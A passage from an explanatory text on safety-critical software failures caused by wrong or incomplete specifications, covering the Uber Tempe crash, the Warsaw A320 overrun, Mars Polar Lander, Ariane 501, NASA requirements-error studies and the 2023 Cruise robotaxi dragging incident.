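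After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, based on video from the car. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even with no reaction from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

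Volvo's brakes came on only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so much of the difference in outcome came from what each system did once it had identified the danger.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors. The simulated system detected Herzberg 50 metres away, as soon as she was fully within range of the radar and in view of the camera, whereas real sensors might have taken longer at night. The results are also slightly better than the system's stated limits suggest. The system could respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph and reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph, but the car was travelling at nearly 44 mph. The NTSB does not explain the difference.

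Tests with real sensors partly support the simulation. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicle safety, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the Tempe car's speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In a European test programme, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds of up to 60 km/h (37 mph). Volvo's system would very probably have made the collision less severe, even if the simulation's figure of 17 out of 20 is too optimistic.

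### The operator

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. A camera facing her showed that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes or so she looked there 23 times. On the first lap, along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

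The safety driver looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The alert came after she looked up, so it could not have prompted her to do so.

Records from a streaming service show that a television programme was playing on Vasquez's account throughout the drive. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. At her sentencing in 2023, her lawyers said instead that she had been looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The phone in the console was out of the camera's view. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, but in either case she was not watching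 the road.

Whether an attentive driver could have prevented the crash depends partly on how early they could have seen Herzberg. Investigators who visited at the same time of night found that people could see much further than the car's video suggests. In the video, Herzberg seems to emerge from darkness about two seconds before impact. In a test four days later, a police officer driving the car saw a colleague in similar dark clothes from 194 metres away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for, so this is an upper limit on the distance at which a driver could have seen Herzberg.

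The NTSB also allowed for drivers' tendency to look mainly at their own lane in a bend. The car left the bend 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. This estimate may be slightly low, because the calculation appears to require the car to have stopped by the time the crash happened, although a braking car would have reached the point of impact later.

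Uber had made inattention more likely and harder to detect. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. After installing tablets in the cars, it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars. That person had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object to phone use.

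Supervisors could review the video from inside the cars but seldom did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving, and the NTSB regarded her distraction as a typical effect of monitoring a machine that rarely fails.

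### Responsibility

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their inattention as contributing causes, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. Uber rarely followed its drug-testing policy and never tested Vasquez, even after the crash. The NTSB found no evidence that drugs or fatigue had affected her, but saw the failure to follow the policy as a sign of how Uber treated its own rules.

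Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing were also contributing factors. She broke state law by crossing in front of an approaching car, 116 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Her blood contained enough methamphetamine to strongly suggest impairment. The NTSB called drug use a possible explanation for her decision to cross, but could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake. The median may also have misled people, because it had a decorative brick surface that looked like a path, although signs prohibited crossing there. The city later replaced the brick with rocks.

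Uber had good reason to expect people to cross where the collision happened. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators regularly met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained the operators for such encounters. But its software could not properly represent a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

The website Visual Expert criticizes the NTSB for leaving the driving software out of its contributing factors. This is a fair criticism of the formal statement of cause, which mentions risk assessment but none of the design rules. But the NTSB's separate list of findings includes the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path, the restriction on emergency braking and the decision to disable Volvo's system.

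In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, after changing most of the rules that had contributed to Herzberg's death. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and could assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk meant to cross. Uber removed action suppression, allowed the ADS to brake hard even if that could only make a crash less severe, and raised the jerk limit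 from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. By the same rough calculation as before, the higher jerk limit alone would let a car travelling at 44.6 mph stop in 32 metres instead of 42.

After the collision, Uber and Volvo resolved the incompatibility between their systems within nine months, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on while the ADS was driving. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority when both tried to brake. Uber also returned to two operators per car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

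Uber then ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before that time. Unlike Volvo's simulation, this test did not assume ideal sensors. But Uber's engineers already knew the details of the crash when they ran it. The new version also included other changes, so the result cannot show which one made the difference.

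Uber also said that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms, but that was at speeds of up to 25 mph, and the problem suppression was meant to solve could be worse at 45 mph. Uber never had to settle the matter in a commercial service of its own. In 2020 it announced the sale of the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, for $4 billion (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

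### Sorting the causes

The misperception lasted from the first radar label until the impact. The process model contained an object in roughly the right place the whole time, but it did not include the pedestrian's movement towards the car's lane. The failure differed from the missed detections in the Tesla crashes.

Mis-specification made that error much harder to recover from. Uber's engineers had decided that the software should discard tracking histories, treat unknown objects as stationary, give pedestrians no goal away from crosswalks and withhold hard braking in an emergency. The software followed all these rules correctly. The rules about histories and goals were part of the perception software, so they also caused misperception. A better classifier might have saved Herzberg by giving her one steady label, but the rule about histories would still have applied to the next object that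 was hard to classify.

Side behaviour had the smallest role. Action suppression withheld braking, as it was designed to. The closest thing to a side behaviour was its combination with the braking limits. Each made needless hard braking less likely, but together they also prevented hard braking for any real obstacle that the car recognised too late and that stayed in its path. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that Uber intended this. Uber did foresee that its radars and brake commands might interfere with Volvo's, and it prevented this by switching off Volvo's system, which might have saved Herzberg.

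## Software that meets a wrong or incomplete specification

Uber's code followed the rules behind the Tempe collision. The fault was in the specification, so better programming would not have corrected it.

### When correct code is safe

In the 1990s the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated three things that people often lump together as "the requirements". The requirement, R, is a condition that people want to hold in the world, such as a car never hitting the vehicle ahead. The specification, S, describes what the software must do with the signals it receives and the commands it sends. The domain assumptions, D, are beliefs about the world outside the software, such as how well tyres grip the road. The software is adequate only if

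S ∧ D ⇒ R

If the software meets its specification and the domain assumptions are true, the requirement must hold. The two-second gap, for example, depends on an assumption about how quickly the car can stop. Rain can make that assumption false even when the specification and the code stay the same.

*Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2014) reprints Jackson's example of a zoo turnstile. Entry costs two coins. Nobody may enter without paying, and anybody who has paid must be able to enter. A programmer who assumes visitors arrive one at a time might write software that takes two coins, lets one person through and only then accepts more coins. But a teacher with twenty children may feed in forty coins as fast as possible while the children go through. The software would reject or swallow most of the coins, and some children who had paid could not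 get in. This failure would come from the programmer's wrong assumption about how people use turnstiles, not from a bug in the code.

Boeing relied on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within seconds if MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, wrongly pushed the nose down.

If D is false, the formula can still be true, but it no longer guarantees R. Proving that the code meets S does not restore the guarantee, because the proof covers only the code and S. Engineers who have written D down can also prove the formula, but to find out whether D is true, they have to study runways, landing legs or rocket trajectories.

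### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway into an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers. The spoilers are wing panels that reduce lift, so that the aircraft's weight rests on its wheels and the brakes can grip. Software prevents the reversers and ground spoilers from deploying in the air, where they could cause a crash. In 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, which has a different design, and all 223 people on board died.

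Airbus's engineers chose signals to indicate that the aircraft was on the ground, because no sensor measures this directly. The reversers could deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed, which required a load of about 6.3 tonnes on each. The spoilers could deploy under the same condition, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

The crew had been warned of wind shear, a sudden change in wind. They approached faster than usual and banked slightly into a crosswind, but the wind had shifted and was now partly behind them. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left leg nine seconds later, at about 1,525 metres. Until then, the left shock absorber was not compressed and the left wheels were not turning on the runway. Neither condition for opening the spoilers and reversers was met, so they stayed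 shut while the aircraft covered 755 metres of wet runway.

These devices had to stay undeployed in flight and be available after landing. The specification secured the first part of this requirement, because an aircraft with both main legs heavily loaded is on the ground. The second part depended on another domain assumption, that an aircraft which has landed will very soon have either its weight on both legs or its wheels spinning on both sides, and this was false at Warsaw. The logic was also partly circular, because the spoilers would have helped to put weight on the wheels, but the software could prevent them from deploying until that weight was detected.

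Flawless code written to the same specification would have delayed the spoilers by the same nine seconds. A looser condition, such as one compressed leg, would have released them sooner but could also release them on an aircraft that touched one wheel and bounced back into the air. The engineers had to choose between these two hazards, and their choice depended on how they expected aircraft to land.

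Poland's investigation commission attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions after the wind-shear warning, but also found that design features of the aircraft had limited their use of the braking systems. The false assumption was therefore one of several causes, and it might have been harmless if the aircraft had approached more slowly or touched down nearer the start of the runway.

### The Mars Polar Lander

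At Warsaw, the assumption failed in conditions that the people who made it had apparently not considered. Some engineers on the Mars Polar Lander project knew about the problem before launch.

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 as it descended to Mars. The spacecraft sent no data during the descent, so a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that managed the mission, had to infer the most probable cause from tests and analysis. Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect touchdown, and the lander was to cut its engines as soon as one leg touched the ground. Tests had shown that the jolt of the legs unfolding, about 1,500 metres up, could briefly trigger the sensors.

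The software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two consecutive positive readings as a touchdown, so a false signal lasting two hundredths of a second was long enough to register as one. It began reading the sensors well before landing to keep the processor's workload steady. It was not supposed to use the readings until the lander was near the ground, and it did not act on them before then. However, it stored a touchdown indication when the legs unfolded and did not clear it. When the lander reached 40 metres and the software began acting on the sensors, the stored indication would have caused it to shut down the engines at once.

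The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. Mars's gravity accelerates a falling object by 3.7 metres per second every second, so the lander would have hit the surface at about

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

The designers had planned for a touchdown at 2.4 metres per second.

The false assumption was that two consecutive positive readings meant a leg had touched the ground. The requirements for the whole lander delayed the use of the readings and were meant to guard against early signals, but the software requirements did not mention the false signals. Programmers who did not know why the delay existed had no reason to clear the stored value. Clearing it at 40 metres would have prevented this failure.

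### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. One estimate put the loss of the rocket and its payload at 1.2 billion Deutschmarks. The failure began in the two inertial reference computers, which calculated the rocket's position and motion. Their software had flown successfully on Ariane 4.

One routine in this software aligned the system before launch. According to Easterbrook (2005), Ariane 4's engineers had left it running for 40 seconds in case the countdown paused between nine and five seconds before launch. On Ariane 5, the routine still ran after lift-off, although it no longer served a purpose. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format, which has a maximum value of 32,767.

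The number always fitted on Ariane 4 because the smaller rocket accelerated more slowly at first and built up less horizontal velocity, as Sommerville (2004) explains in *Software Engineering Case Studies*. Its engineers had concluded that an overflow was physically impossible. They protected some other conversions but left this one unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. When they moved the software to Ariane 5, they thought it unwise to change code that worked.

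About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large. The backup computer shut down, and the active one shut down a moment later for the same reason. Both shutdowns were part of the design. The active computer then sent out diagnostic data, which the main flight computer treated as flight data. The main computer commanded the engine nozzles to swivel as far as they could, and the rocket veered off course and disintegrated.

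The engineers wrongly assumed that the horizontal value would stay within its old range, as it had until the rocket changed. They also wrongly assumed that a serious error in a reference computer would come from a random hardware fault, in which case it makes sense to shut the computer down and switch to the backup. But the backup ran an identical program on almost identical data, so it was likely to fail in the same way.

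To explain why nobody noticed that the range had become wrong, *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) points out that the Ariane 4 code had no mechanism to store, inspect or check the assumption about its environment. An engineer reading the code would see an unprotected conversion, but not why it had once been safe. Sommerville adds that engineers did not test the unneeded function because Ariane 5 had no requirement for it. The inertial system simulators they used in system tests did not produce the error.

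### What checking a specification can find

Engineers can find some bad requirements before anyone writes code. Ladkin and Sieker retell an example from a chemical plant whose long requirements document covered the same warning in three places. One passage required a message to the operator whenever the system sent the signal HOT. Another required it when the system sent HOT and the temperature was above 60 degrees. A third required a message on the screen at maximum temperature unless no operator was on site, with an exception for temperatures below 60 degrees. Each passage might look reasonable by itself, but a programmer could not tell from all three when the message should appear.

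Translating requirements into formal logic helps expose such conflicts. A team that did this for the flight guidance system of a complex aircraft had to change almost all of the original requirements, which it had expected to be complete and consistent.

Completeness is harder to check than consistency because contradictions appear in the specification and missing requirements do not. Ladkin and Sieker conclude that engineers can check only relative completeness, which means completeness against a chosen list of criteria. For example, they could check that the software has a response for every possible value of every sensor. The Mars Polar Lander's requirements could pass if the criteria didn't cover false signals from unfolding legs. *Lessons from Mistakes*, an article on satellite failures, makes a similar point about inspections, which can check flight equipment only against requirements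 that engineers know about.

Such omissions still occur despite knowledge of the earlier accidents. In December 2019, Boeing's uncrewed Starliner capsule failed to reach the International Space Station because its mission clock was about 11 hours wrong. The capsule had copied the time from its rocket too early, before the terminal count, the final part of the countdown. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) quotes the later explanation that the software "lacked that terminal count requirement". The false assumption was that the rocket's clock would already be right when the capsule read it.

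### Errors found before and after launch

Individual accidents show how a wrong specification can cause a loss, but not how often this happens. Some of the best-known evidence on frequency comes from a 1993 study by Robyn Lutz, an engineer at JPL, who examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classed 209 of them (87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo) as safety-related, meaning that they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

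A later summary, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), which shares its title with Lutz's paper, describes four kinds of fault.

| Kind of fault | What was wrong | Lutz's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A function was present but did not do what the requirements called for | 52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo |
| Operating | A necessary operation was missing | Often a check that input data were reasonable |
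| Conditional | A limit or condition had the wrong value | 73% of these faults were safety-related |
| Interface | The software interacted wrongly with another component | Mostly traced to poor communication between teams |

Lutz then looked for the human error behind each fault. For behavioural, operating and conditional faults, the error was most often a failure to recognise or understand a requirement. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from misunderstandings between teams, often between software developers and the engineers responsible for the whole spacecraft. The Mars Polar Lander later failed in much the same way.

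The largest group, behavioural faults, consists of code that did not meet its requirements. In Zave and Jackson's formula, the code failed to satisfy the specification, S, although S itself may have been correct. Lutz links these faults to requirements because the programmers had misunderstood what was required. Another analyst could reasonably call them programming errors, so the share of errors "due to requirements" depends on whether misunderstandings count.

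*Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz's later paper with Inés Carmen Mikulski, separates missing requirements from misunderstood ones. It examines 326 reports of unexpected behaviour during tests of NASA's twin Mars rovers and the 189 most critical reports from seven spacecraft that had already launched.

| What the report revealed | Testing (326 reports) | After launch (189 critical reports) |
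|---|---|---|
| New requirement, solved by changing the software | 35 | 11 |
| New requirement, solved by changing a procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstanding, solved by changing documents | 5 | 3 |
| Misunderstanding, with no change made | 22 | 4 |
| Total involving requirements | 65 (20%) | 25 (13%) |

New requirements account for about 12 per cent of the testing reports and 10 per cent of the critical reports after launch. In the other cases, the software behaved correctly but surprised the people using it. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it. In another case, a tester expected a switched-off component to reject commands, but it carried them out when it restarted. Lutz and Mikulski treat such surprises as warnings, because behaviour that confuses testers may also confuse operators during a mission.

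More testing reports showed a similar pattern. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) looked at 463 reports from the rovers. Of the 218 about the flight software, 46 involved incomplete or missing requirements. Many of these involved timing or start-up conditions, such as a component having to wait for a motor to finish its first movement.

In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied the 44 critical post-launch reports that concerned spacecraft flight software. Fifteen led to changes in the code alone, nine to changes in the design logic and 11 to new requirements. The rest concerned maintenance problems or special cases, or were unclassified. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events, including a cloud of debris that temporarily prevented a spacecraft from working out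 its position. The other four compensated for hardware problems, such as a damaged solar panel that could not unfold properly.

Lutz and Mikulski were surprised to find that the earlier requirements had rarely been incorrect. The requirements had mostly omitted situations that nobody had foreseen. The researchers took this as a sign that testing removes many requirements errors before launch, but they doubted that better analysis during development could easily prevent the rest.

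These counts give every report equal weight, regardless of the damage. The seven spacecraft included the Mars Polar Lander and the Mars Climate Orbiter, both of which NASA lost. An omission that destroys a spacecraft matters far more than one that restarts a component, so 13 per cent of reports could account for a larger or smaller share of the actual losses.

### Are these errors visible only in hindsight?

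After an accident, anyone can write a requirement that would have prevented it. Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, argue that this makes "requirements error" a tempting label for almost any accident. They describe the reasoning as hindsight bias, in which people assume that the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, and so must have failed to capture a requirement. Under that reasoning, no accident could count as evidence against the theory that requirements errors cause accidents.

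The main case is a Boeing 717 that lost power in its right engine shortly after taking off from Launceston, Australia, in October 2002. Both channels of the engine's electronic controller had shut down. In one, the software had filled unused memory with ones, and an error check failed because some of them had changed to zeros. In the other, solder joints had cracked. The engine's fuel valve closed when it lost power, as its designers intended. The crew landed safely on the other engine.

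One analyst could say that the requirements failed to anticipate changes in the memory, another that the choice of ones was a design decision, and a third that the requirements already called for resistance to such changes but the engineers failed to verify it. Johnson and Holloway object that arguing over the software can distract from the hardware, since both channels used the same type of resistor and went through the same temperature cycles. Less than three weeks later, the aircraft lost power in its other engine, apparently for similar reasons.

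Explanations of the Ariane 501 failure differ largely over whose job it was to notice the problem. The official inquiry blamed specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system. The computer scientists Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer called it a reuse error, because the engineers had reused a module without stating the range of inputs it could accept. In a 1998 paper, Peter Ladkin called it a requirements error, although he thought the programming language was partly to blame. *The Ariane Flight Failure* rejects both software specification and software design as the real cause. It blames a failure to capture the requirements of the whole rocket and its environment, together with the design of the rocket's on-board computing system.

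Such differences also affect statistics. Johnson and Holloway compare two surveys of bug reports. Otto Vinter attributed 24 per cent of more than 1,000 reports to requirements, while Boris Beizer attributed only 8 per cent of more than 16,000. Johnson and Holloway doubt that Beizer's projects, which the US government had funded, were three times as good at requirements. A likelier explanation is that Vinter used nine broad categories and Beizer used several dozen. Johnson and Holloway also cite a review in which the UK's Health and Safety Executive attributed roughly 40 per cent of incidents involving industrial control systems to requirements.

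All these shares are far below the figure of over 90 per cent that people sometimes repeat. Johnson and Holloway quote it from a bracketed remark in Ladkin's paper on Ariane. Ladkin wrote that over 90 per cent of failures in safety-critical systems were requirements errors "according to a JPL study that has become folklore", but his reference list includes no JPL study. He added that he believed Knight and Leveson had found the same.

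Lutz's 1993 paper is a plausible source for the claim, since it came from JPL and dealt with safety-related errors, but nothing in Ladkin's paper confirms this. It would also be weak support, because it counted errors that testers had caught, not failures in use. Knight and Leveson's best-known experiment fits even less well. It compared 27 programs written independently to one specification and counted how often several failed on the same input. Because every program had the same requirements, the experiment could not measure what share of failures comes from requirements.

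The figure of over 90 per cent therefore has no traceable basis. Leveson's looser claim, that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, is harder to dismiss. Prokop's NASA study traced a large share of incidents to missing code, which supports the idea that omissions are a leading cause but does not show that flawed requirements cause most accidents involving software. The surveys of bug reports are weak evidence about accidents either way, because most bugs never hurt anyone.

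Criticism of a specification is harder to dismiss as hindsight when evidence from before the accident shows what the engineers knew or assumed. The Mars Polar Lander's false signals had already appeared in tests, and Ariane 4's engineers had deliberately left the conversion unprotected because of the range of values expected on their rocket. In both cases, someone who checked the assumption against the available facts could have found the mismatch. The Warsaw case is less clear, because engineers knew that aircraft sometimes land on one leg first and that wheels can slide on water, but it was harder to foresee that the two together could delay braking for nine seconds.

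### When examples replace written rules

Airbus's engineers could write down their test for "on the ground", and investigators could read it afterwards, but nobody can write a comparable rule for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. Engineers instead collect images, have people label the pedestrians in them, and train a neural network to reproduce the labels. They may still write a requirement such as "detect pedestrians within 60 metres", but what counts as a pedestrian depends largely on the examples and the labellers' instructions, so the training set becomes part of the specification.

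When software learns from data, a missing requirement can take the form of missing examples. In a hypothetical test set of 100,000 pedestrians, 500 are pushing bicycles. A detector with a target of finding 99 per cent of the pedestrians can miss 1,000, so it could miss everyone pushing a bicycle and still meet the target. Uber's software had a rule that gave pedestrians no goal away from crosswalks, which an engineer could find in the code. If a network had instead learned to predict movement from recordings with few crossings away from crosswalks, no single line of code would show the omission.

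Labelling instructions can also introduce errors. If labellers must skip anyone less than a quarter visible, the detector may learn to ignore a pedestrian whose head has just appeared above a parked van. If the test images are labelled the same way, failing to detect her will not count as a miss. The detector will then meet its specification, but the specification will leave out one of the people the car most needs to notice.

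The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 uses the term "functional insufficiency" for a design limit that can create a hazard even though no hardware or code is defective. The standard distinguishes insufficient specification from insufficient performance, but the two can be hard to tell apart in learned perception. A detector that misses people pushing bicycles may have been trained on too few examples of them, or it may have learned the wrong pattern despite having plenty.

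One way to recover a usable specification is to state which errors the rest of the vehicle can tolerate, instead of defining a pedestrian pixel by pixel. The braking-based measures that Kaul and colleagues proposed in 2026 could serve this purpose. A requirement could set a strict limit on missed detections when the vehicle needs to make an emergency stop, and a looser limit when it needs to brake only gently.

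Engineers could use Popov and colleagues' 2025 model to work backwards from an acceptable accident probability to a maximum miss rate for each driving situation. In the formula, S would then include a permitted error rate, and R would limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

This approach needs its own domain assumption, that the recordings used to measure the miss rate resemble the roads where the car will drive. Some differences are easy to state, such as the scarcity of snow in data collected only in Arizona. It is much harder to list every combination of clothing, posture and lighting that is too rare in the recordings for the measured rate to apply.

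## Safety functions and fallback manoeuvres that cause harm

Engineers give control software emergency stops, pull-over manoeuvres and ways of asking a human for help, for use when something has already gone wrong. These functions also depend on domain assumptions, and they run in the conditions where those assumptions are least likely to hold. Any unintended harm they cause is a side behaviour.

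A function may run in a situation its designers did not plan for, as the Ariane 4 alignment routine did when it kept running after Ariane 5 had lifted off. Two functions that are each correct alone may issue conflicting commands. A fallback, which the software uses when normal operation is no longer possible, may rely on wrong information about the system's own state.

After a fault or a crash, an automated car's standard fallback is for its automated driving system (ADS) to try to reach a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if a lower-risk option is available.

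Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, matched its cars' fallback manoeuvres to the severity of the malfunction. The cars monitored their own equipment and sorted malfunctions into five degraded states. In the mildest state, the car finished its shift. In the middle one, it pulled over. In the worst, it had lost its main driving system and stopped quickly in its lane. After a collision, a separate protocol determined whether the car pulled over or stayed where it was, based on what it had hit, which part of the car was struck and how hard.

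### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody on board ran over a pedestrian in central San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, wrote the main technical account. Cruise (2024) published it with many passages blacked out, together with a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into one timeline.

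The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

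In the table, time zero is the moment when the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk; the Cruise car is accelerating at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; the car has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph (28 km/h) |
| −2.0 | The software drops her track and detects her only intermittently from then on |
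| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
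| 3.8 | Traction control reacts to a spinning wheel |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds puts the car into a degraded state, which makes it stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with a rear wheel on her legs |

During the second movement the car reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Remote assistants in Arizona had a live connection within five seconds of the impact, but the car had moved off without waiting for them. According to Koopman, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

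### Why the car moved again

The collision software had to choose between an emergency stop, after which the car stays where it is, and an "outermost lane stop", in which it pulls over. The software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so Exponent ruled out the lost pedestrian label as a cause of the second movement.

The woman's position mattered because the software used an object's last tracked position to work out which part of the car had been hit. In the final moments, the lidar could see little of her except a raised leg bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It therefore recorded a frontal collision as a side impact, which the protocol treated as less severe and which required the car to pull over.

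The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had no need to move. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not treat the spot as an acceptable stopping place. Exponent identified the software's misclassification of the collision as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. The car would probably have stayed still if either the classification or the map had been correct.

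Koopman thinks the design should not have depended on either. Maps will always contain errors, and this car had just lost track of a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit a few feet away. He argues that the car should have needed a remote assistant's approval before moving, and that no car should move after a collision until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, is known.

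A camera on the left side showed the trapped woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The automated driving system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The spinning wheel was also evidence that she was there, but the software did not link it to a trapped person.

A monitor for equipment faults eventually stopped the car. Her legs were in the way of the left rear wheel, so it turned by a different amount from the others, which the monitor treated as a malfunction. The stop was also a side effect, and a lucky one, because Cruise had built the monitor to detect failures in the car itself.

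The only reason Exponent's published text gives for the pull-over rule is to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that the rule may have been a response to months of public criticism of robotaxis that blocked the road. This is a guess, but it is plausible because San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about blocked streets and disrupted emergency scenes.

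### A defect without a failure

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision or the dragging. Yet Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems as defective.

Both statements can be true, because Exponent was looking for equipment or code that had stopped working as designed, whereas a recall concerns whether the design is safe. The hazard came from functional insufficiencies, or design limits. Koopman cites the collision as an example of why engineers must look for these as well as for implementation defects.

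The collision involved an insufficiency of performance, because the lidar and tracking software could not locate a person right against the car. It also involved an insufficiency of specification, because the protocol allowed the car to move off a twentieth of a second after stopping on top of a presumed pedestrian.

The mislabelled lane edge was a wrong entry in the car's data, which most engineers would call an ordinary fault, so it fits neither description. Exponent's finding therefore holds only if "software" excludes the map.

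Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between about 5 and 40 per cent, so the lowest rate in Cruise's range looks doubtful. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would have between one such collision every two years and five a year.

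The remedy was a software update that Cruise said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The update changed what the car did after a collision, but not how it drove around pedestrians. NHTSA had opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars drove around pedestrians two weeks after the crash. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

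California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Its Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging when they met the day after the crash. Cruise's law firm found that company staff had played, or tried to play, the full video at that meeting but had not mentioned the dragging.

### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

Cruise wrote in its announcement of the two reports that a hit-and-run driver had launched the woman into the path of its car, "which unavoidably struck her". The police also considered the Nissan's driver most at fault. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

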